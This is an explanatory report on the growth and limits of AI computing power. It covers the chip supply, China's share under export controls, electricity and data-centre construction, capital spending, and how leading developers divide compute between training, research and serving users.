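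### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these H100-equivalents were in operation if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two.

Epoch AI has published two estimates of growth in the supply of AI computing power. The older is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer, published on 29 October 2026, is 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI fitted both trends to quarterly sales, although it presents the older figure as growth in total available capacity. The older figure is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as the H100 arrived.

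For forecasts from 2026 onwards, 2.5 is the better figure. It is below the whole range of the older estimate, and it leaves out a surge that is unlikely to recur. The stock still grew faster than that in 2025, but it cannot do so for long if sales keep growing at 2.5-fold. Its growth in any year is

growth of stock = 1 + (new sales ÷ stock at the start of the year)

The table applies this to Epoch AI's estimates up to 2025, then assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold every year. It does not account for chips wearing out.

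| Year | Sold in the year (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end (million) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | – |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 20 | 2.9-fold |
| 2026 (assumed) | 33 | 53 | 2.6-fold |
| 2027 (assumed) | 82 | 135 | 2.55-fold |
| 2028 (assumed) | 205 | 339 | 2.52-fold |

The reason is that the stock is the sum of past sales. If sales F have grown g-fold a year for a long time, the stock is

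F × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = F × g/(g − 1)

When g is 2.5, the stock equals 1.67 times the latest year's sales, so the stock and sales grow at the same rate. At the end of 2025, the stock was about 1.8 million H100-equivalents below that level because sales before 2024 had been so low. The gap stays at 1.8 million as the stock grows, so it hardly matters within two years.

The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. Multiplying the 20 million by 3.3 every year would give 719 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, more than twice the figure in the table.

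Data from 2026 fits the slower path so far. Chip sales had reached 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* would bring that to about 33 million by mid-2026.

Growth could slow further. Epoch AI sees some signs that it already has, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of its July quarter. But shipments of Google's chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom, which handles their production, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2.5 times the year before and more than all the AI chips in the table up to the end of 2023.

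Sales can therefore grow rapidly during a memory shortage. What the shortage rules out, for now, is a return to the growth of 2023.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that its count uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s. Using 16-bit speed would give 2.3.

The unit ignores memory, so the count treats the H200 as equal to the H100, although the H200 has 76% more memory and can hold far more conversations at once. This omission is serious during a memory shortage, because a manufacturer could keep the count growing by putting less memory on each chip, and users would notice the difference before it showed up in the statistics.

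The count also leaves out smaller manufacturers, such as Cerebras and Groq, and includes chips that are no longer in service. Neither should affect the total much, because the five companies covered make the large majority of AI chips and most of the chips counted are less than two years old.

Errors in the sales estimates could matter more, because manufacturers rarely publish exact numbers. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips typically run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Its estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which provides over 60% of the total, and least reliable for Amazon.

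### China's chips and export controls

China gets a small share of this supply, in large part because of export controls. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. When the United States restricted those too in October 2023, Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100.

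Further controls followed in April 2025 on the H20 and a similar chip from AMD. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 362,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third. After this drop, Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed (Epoch AI).

Huawei's output is growing but is still small by world standards. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei made about 400,000 Ascend 910B chips and 50,000 of the newer 910C in 2024, and about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. The table compares Huawei's output with sales of the chips Nvidia designed for China.

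| H100-equivalents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips designed for China | 146,000 | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | no estimate | 180,000 | 530,000 |
| Share of world sales | at least 11% | 6% | 5% |

Huawei's output nearly tripled in 2025 and more than made up for the loss of Nvidia's H20 chips. China's share of world sales still fell slightly because sales elsewhere grew faster.

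Sources disagree about how much of Huawei's output China could have produced alone. The US Commerce Department put total production of Ascend chips in 2025 at only 200,000. You et al. suggest that this figure may count only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported HBM until the United States tightened its rules. If so, about three-quarters of the 2025 chips contained imported parts, and Huawei will need domestic replacements once its stocks of those parts run out.

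Controls on chipmaking equipment make those replacements harder to produce. IFP, a think tank that argues for strict controls, blames them for Huawei's inability to manufacture at scale. The global HBM shortage adds to the problem, because even a supplier outside the reach of US rules would have little to spare. However, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its production of the 910C in 2026, from an estimated 300,000 or so in 2025.

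Estimates of China's total stock vary by almost a factor of two. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. This is close to the sum of the official sales in the table, and about 6% of the world's stock. But customs records suggest that China, including the chips it makes itself, has ended up with about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

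Smuggling probably explains part of the gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The mismatch may have other explanations, and Malaysia is only one of several smuggling routes. Neither estimate of the stock includes data centres that Chinese companies rent outside China, a practice US rules generally allow (Epoch AI).

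The United States has since loosened its restrictions on one chip, with a January 2026 rule that allows Nvidia to export H200s to China, up to half the number it has sold in the United States. Bloomberg put the maximum at about a million chips, which would have nearly twice the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters must also show that these sales will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. That is hard to show for newly made H200s because HBM is sold out, but Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the start of 2026.

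## Electricity, construction time and money

AI chips need a data centre and the electricity to run it. The largest AI data centre in late 2026 went from newly cleared land to more than a gigawatt of power in 21 months, so electricity and construction have so far delayed the biggest clusters but not prevented them. Paying for much larger clusters may be harder. Five American technology companies already invest about as much cash as their businesses generate, and if their spending kept growing at its recent pace, it would pass $2 trillion a year by 2028.

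### From watts per chip to gigawatts per site

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI. The rest of the server roughly doubles this, and cooling and other equipment in the building add another 10–30%, so an H100 needs about 1,500 to 1,800 watts in total. The first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, fits this estimate, with a peak demand of about 150 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 watts per chip.

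For newer hardware, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to estimate the total power it needs. That gives about 30 gigawatts (GW) for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 running at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The chips alone would take about 12 GW, which probably explains why The Decoder's figure of a little over 10 GW is so much lower.

The largest operating site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis and owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its IT power, the capacity available to computing hardware, at 1,246 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Cooling would bring the site's total to roughly 1,700 MW under Epoch AI's usual assumption for such operators. The table combines this estimate with the history in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

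| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (land clearing) | 0 | 0 | – |
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | – |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | $58.0 billion |

By June the site had about 440,000 Nvidia chips, each needing about 2,150 watts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings, and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

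Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that computing per watt grows about 40% a year, which matches the improvement in leading AI chips.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

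How much power will a single training run need by 2030? EPRI and Epoch AI calculate it from three trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in computing per watt × growth in run length)

They assume that

- training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9
- computing per watt improves by 33–52% a year, where the higher figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic
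- runs get 10–20% longer each year, down from 26–50% in the past, because many already last more than 100 days

With the middle values, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. Allowing for uncertainty in all three trends gives a range of 2.2- to 2.9-fold. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would draw 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The 2030 range is wide because small differences in yearly growth compound over almost five years.

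The assumption about run length is the least certain. If runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in training compute instead of building larger clusters to compensate. Epoch AI also warns that the forecast does not model electricity supply in detail, so its upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

Construction plans fit the lower end better. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 4.2 GW of IT power by then. But Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and construction may not have started yet on some of the largest sites of 2028. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in less than 16 months.

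Developers can also split a run across several sites, and one site can serve several users. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor both use Colossus 2, so the site's size is not a measure of SpaceXAI's largest training run.

### The case that electricity is the limit

American electricity supply has barely grown for decades, but Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and considers the country's energy system unprepared for such growth. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres of all kinds will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now, a range 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. Reaching even the low end would require developers to finish most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning (EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026)).

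Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, because the utility may have to build new transmission lines and transformers. Goldman Sachs has warned that the power bottleneck could severely restrict the AI industry's growth (Fortune, 2025). Texas has more of the large sites Epoch AI tracks than any other state. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, could in principle grow to 20 buildings, but the grid operator could supply only eight of them at first (The Information).

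Some chips have gone unused for lack of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company was short of power rather than GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes. Ma explains that chips sit idle without powered buildings to house them. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* reaches a similar conclusion from a cost model of data centres, in which the time needed to get power matters most to developers.

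Local opposition can also slow construction. In April 2026, legislators in Maine voted to ban new data centres above 20 MW until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but legislators in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. By one count, opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025 (Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*).

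### The case that electricity is only a delay

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues the opposite. Epoch AI expects power to add months, not years, to construction. It argues that US electricity supply stagnated because demand did, citing prices that barely rose after inflation. AI chips also cost about ten times as much as the power for a leading data centre, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of chips and power by only about 18%.

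Companies willing to pay more can generate electricity on site, usually from natural gas. SpaceXAI powered Colossus 2 with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes on-site gas as how AI developers bypass the grid. The largest proposed campuses would run entirely on their own power, according to *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (Uptime Institute, 2026). In Texas, some developers combine on-site generation with a grid connection (SemiAnalysis).

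Epoch AI tests its case against American AI data centres needing 100 GW by 2030, more than the 30–80 GW it expects. It looks at three sources.

GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest gas turbine makers, plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. The United States has recently provided between 20% and 40% of each company's revenue. If it takes a similar share of the turbines, it will get 40–80 GW. Grid planners would count on about four-fifths of that capacity at peak demand, and AI companies would have to outbid other American buyers for much of it. Smaller turbines arrive in 18–24 months instead of 36–48, but can cost over 50% more.

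At the 2024 rate of installation, the United States would add 200 GW of solar capacity in five years. Epoch AI counts only a fifth of that, or 40 GW, as useful to data centres. A data centre could avoid waiting for a grid connection by running on its own panels and batteries, but Epoch AI knew of none at gigawatt scale that planned to run mainly on solar.

**Spare grid capacity.** Utilities build for the hottest and coldest days, so the grid has spare power most of the time. One study found that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25%, making the cuts when demand peaks. Google has agreed to make such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee. Nobody has tried this at anything near 76 GW, and data centre companies objected when PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed making the cuts compulsory if too few volunteered.

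Together these could cover 100 GW, although the margin depends heavily on the untested third source.

The delay at Abilene gives some support to the estimate of months rather than years. The first eight buildings were due to reach full capacity by mid-2026. By November the campus had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, roughly equal to the 400,000 Blackwell chips OpenAI had planned. That made it about four or five months late, though power may not have been the reason. An expansion for Microsoft there is due to start operating in September 2027, according to Epoch AI.

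By spring 2026, there was also reportedly a shortage of chips. According to Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, cited in the Hindustan Times article, there were not enough to fill the data centres then under construction. The rental price of an H100 had risen about 30% since November, but a shortage of either new chips or powered buildings could have caused this, since both make chips already in service more valuable. Chipmakers were also reporting sold-out production, which is hard to explain if power was the only constraint.

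Plentiful electricity does not guarantee large computing capacity. Ma describes China's energy supply as a solved problem, but a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The evidence so far suggests that companies prepared to pay can get the power they need, but with a delay. Local opposition could be a more lasting obstacle, because a company cannot simply pay more when a state refuses to allow construction. If only a few states refuse, developers can build elsewhere.

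### The lead-time argument

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would soon slow even if chips and electricity remained available. The argument runs as follows:

1. Returns on much larger clusters are uncertain, and an overestimate would be very expensive. Investors will therefore expand in stages of perhaps tenfold instead of a thousandfold at once.
2. Before they pay for the next stage, investors wait to see what the models from the last one earn.
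3. Larger stages have longer lead times, meaning more time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Each tenfold increase adds about a year.
4. Investors therefore wait longer and longer between stages, and growth slows.

As evidence of investors' caution, Epoch AI cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024 met with disbelief. It bases the third premise on these estimates:

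| Main constraint | One developer's investment in computing | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

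From the first row to the last, investment grows about ten-thousandfold and the lead time lengthens by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware in mid-2025. Epoch AI assumed this would grow 2.2-fold a year, based on the rise in the company's annual spending on compute from about $6 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

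A year per tenfold increase causes a delay of several years, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, because the delays accumulate. Suppose that each stage is a 2.2-fold increase and the first takes one year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each stage takes about four months longer than the one before, and the fifth takes nearly two and a half years. This simple version comes close to Epoch AI's dates and shows how much they depend on the assumptions.

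| Initial growth per year | Lead time added by each tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | none | late 2030 |
| 2.2-fold | 4 months | early 2032 |
| 2.2-fold | 8 months | mid-2033 |
| 2.2-fold | 1 year | late 2034 |
| 3-fold | none | spring 2029 |
| 3-fold | 1 year | late 2031 |

Epoch AI is unsure about the size of the effect. Its main calculation uses a year, but it also suggests that the increase might be four months instead of eight. It accepts that better benchmarks could let investors judge a model's value before customers do, and that a government programme or more automation could speed up construction. The argument applies to a company's whole stock of computing hardware, so training runs could keep growing for another year or two if they took a larger share of it.

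### How the argument has held up

The first Colossus was already a counterexample when Epoch AI made its argument. xAI built it in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes one to two years. Colossus 2 is further evidence against the argument. SpaceXAI installed $35.8 billion worth of capacity within 16 months of clearing the land, while the table lists two to three years for less than that, although planning must have begun before the land was cleared. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to be completed in late 2029 or 2030, but by November 2026 it expected completion in 2028.

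Chip factories are harder to build quickly. C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, says a new one takes two to three years to build, with no shortcuts. The third premise therefore looks too pessimistic for data centres but more reasonable for the factories that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably require.

The second premise matters more, because a longer lead time does not slow growth if a company orders earlier. Growth slows only if investors refuse to commit before they see results, and so far they have committed well ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to 5 GW of capacity. OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 GW running but planned to have more than 9 GW by 2029 (Epoch AI's *AI energy use*). Companies can still cancel or shrink such plans if revenue disappoints, so the argument is partly right that investors are cautious.

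Growth has been faster than the assumed 2.2-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth in the largest clusters has not slowed either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, compared with every seven months for the largest site since August 2024.

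These comparisons are inexact because spending includes rent, which rises when chips are scarce, and the two companies may be growing partly at the expense of others. Worldwide, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year. Still, no sign of the predicted slowdown had appeared by late 2026, and the first trillion-dollar cluster now looks likely before 2035 unless funding runs short.

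### How long spending can keep growing

The five largest builders of data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned capital spending of more than $750 billion for 2026, three times as much as in 2024. In August 2025, EPRI estimated that such companies would spend over $370 billion that year. These figures cover everything the companies build, not only AI data centres.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, equal to 2% of US output. Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres that year, about as much as one company's trillion-dollar cluster would cost. According to Epoch AI, US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

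If the five companies tripled their spending again in two years, it would reach about $2.3 trillion in 2028. Another tripling would bring it to $6.8 trillion in 2030, or about a fifth of the current US economy. The first increase is conceivable if AI revenue grows very quickly, but the second would require AI to have already transformed the economy.

The companies' own cash will not cover this spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If cash flow then grew by 20% a year, an illustrative assumption, they would need about $1.2 trillion from lenders and shareholders in 2028 alone. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had together borrowed more than $100 billion by the end of April 2026. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but that does not rule out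 financing problems a few years later.

Suppliers are more cautious than their customers. The 50 or so largest makers of chips, servers and related equipment have raised their capital spending by only half since 2024, because they fear that factories will end up idle. Companies waiting for chips experience this choice as a shortage, and some of their extra spending will go into higher prices instead of more hardware.

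If spending stopped growing, the supply of new computing power would depend on how quickly chips became cheaper. Within one generation of chips, the cost of Colossus 2 per H100-equivalent fell only slightly, from about $33,000 in October 2025 to $32,000 in June 2026.

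## How developers divide compute between training, research and users

The five AI developers with the most computing power used a little under 40% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, on the best available estimates. Most of that power went to experiments and to serving users. At OpenAI in 2024, the training runs that produced released models took only about 7% of compute spending. A developer's largest run therefore depends on two shares as well as on the world supply of chips:

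largest run = world's chips × developer's share × run's share × useful speed per chip × length of run

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A tenth of that capacity, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, would perform about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All of it would perform ten times as much in the same time. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, a tenfold increase would otherwise take two and a half years.

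### Who uses the world's AI chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI converted these figures to H100-equivalents and concluded that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation. It estimated that the five largest developers together used less than half.

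Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in September. The table adds figures for 2024 from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
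| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Total | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | – |

The five developers' 2025 total is 38% of the world's operating chips if new chips take one quarter to go into service. If they take two quarters, the share is higher because fewer chips were running worldwide. But the estimates for Google and Meta are based on chips bought, so those would also fall, and the five developers would still have slightly less than half. Their combined computing power grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of chips grew 2.9-fold.

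These figures count the chips a developer uses, which can differ greatly from the chips it owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power and rent it from companies like these. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but use much of that capacity for other things.

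Google has disclosed that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. Its share of the whole is then

(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

Google has published neither percentage, so DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI. Similarly, Meta probably uses about half of its chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users.

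The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure based on power. Anthropic's total depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, although Anthropic's known data centres are consistent with the figure.

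### How long the largest developers can outgrow the industry

A developer that starts with a small share of the world's chips can grow faster than the industry for a time by taking a larger share. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. After t years, their share is

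20% × (4/3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

To quadruple their stock of chips each year, the companies must add three times what they already have. The world's stock triples, so the world adds twice what it has. The companies therefore need a share of each year's new chips that is 1.5 times their share of the stock at the start of the year.

| Year | Share of stock at start | Share of new chips needed | Share of stock at end |
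|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 84% |

In the sixth year they would need more chips than the industry makes. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, they would need 40% of new chips in the first year, 64% in the second and slightly more than all of them in the third, which would be 2028 if the first year is 2026.

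OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power probably grew about fourfold in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, and newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Dylan Patel estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the two companies are taking about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. His estimates are close to the first two rows of the table, although he counts gigawatts instead of chips.

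The later rows are much less certain. Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay $25–50 million a year for each megawatt to get 70% of new capacity in 2028, compared with the usual $10–15 million. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell them that much at any price. The two companies can afford to outbid others only because their models earn more per chip, and Patel notes that safety concerns or regulation could keep their best models off the market. Long contracts also tie up many existing chips, though a developer can sometimes take over chips that a competitor is using.

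Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers as a group can grow only as fast as the industry. Even with cheaper chips, they could keep quadrupling after that only if worldwide spending on AI data centres more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, because flat spending still adds chips every year. A developer could also enlarge its biggest training run without new chips by reassigning some that it uses for research or for serving users.

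### Final runs, experiments and inference

The most detailed estimate of how a developer divides its compute is for OpenAI in 2024. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and brings research and development (R&D), including training, to $5 billion.

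The final run is the one that produces the released model. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give a cost of about $400 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in this period made up 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, or about $480 million. The rest of that R&D spending went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

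Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final training runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Z.ai's low share does not fit the idea that a developer that follows others might need fewer experiments because it can learn what works from them.

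These figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the cost, because chips used for experiments spend more time idle or on failed jobs. A yearly average also does not show how many chips a run occupies while it lasts. OpenAI probably had around 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, so GPT-4.5 would have used between a fifth and a half of them for several months.

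Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The newest figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used to estimate the company's split for the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | R&D, including final runs | Serving users |
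|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% | at most 34% |

Anthropic's R&D figures include its staff's use of Claude, and the filing gives no separate figure for final training runs. Patel describes a typical leading developer as using 50% of its compute for research, 10% for building the models it releases and 40% for inference. He says pretraining Anthropic's Mythos, a leading model of 2026, took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At the average efficiency of Anthropic's chips, that is at most about 170,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months at 40% utilisation.

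He says Anthropic had far more capacity than that. In his view, a developer might leave most of its chips out of the main run because it is hard to put them all on one site or coordinate several sites, and because generating more attempts during reinforcement learning does not always improve the model. These are partly engineering limits, so a developer could not immediately switch all its chips to one run.

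### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Neither model's total is known exactly, but GPT-4.5's estimated cluster and training dates imply between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

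Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a way of improving models that takes less compute. After the main training run, called pretraining, developers tune the model in a stage called post-training. From around September 2024, they used much more reinforcement learning in this stage. The model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks, and a checker scores the results. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely.

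Until then, most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. For a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add only $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining, which in this example would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

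Applying the same methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model would have been slower and more expensive, because reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and the model has to generate every attempt. Reinforcement learning also needs suitable problems, which take time to design. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models were better at programming and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

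The number of chips was another obstacle. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, so it would have used about half the company's chips for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed chips for users and experiments.

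Half may be too low. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 325,000 H100s. That is 65% of You's total and 84% of the 386,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2024. By one estimate, inference was already using about 44% of OpenAI's compute, so the run would have required cutting service to users.

GPT-5 mainly reflects a choice OpenAI made during a chip shortage. The company could have waited until it had more chips, or served fewer people for three months, but reinforcement learning was a faster way to get a better model. The physical limits on spreading a run across chips mattered little, since utilisation should not start to fall until about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the end of 2025, the same run would have needed only 19% of OpenAI's chips.

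Although GPT-5's final training run used less compute, experiments probably more than made up for the difference, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $8 billion or $9 billion in 2025.

The advantage of reinforcement learning could not last as its compute grew. By one estimate, developers were increasing that compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, it would reach the same level in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because it consists largely of generating text. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining on the Chinese developers' chips and at most 20% for reinforcement learning. A run that relies more on reinforcement learning therefore occupies more chips for the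 same total FLOP.

### The rationing of 2026

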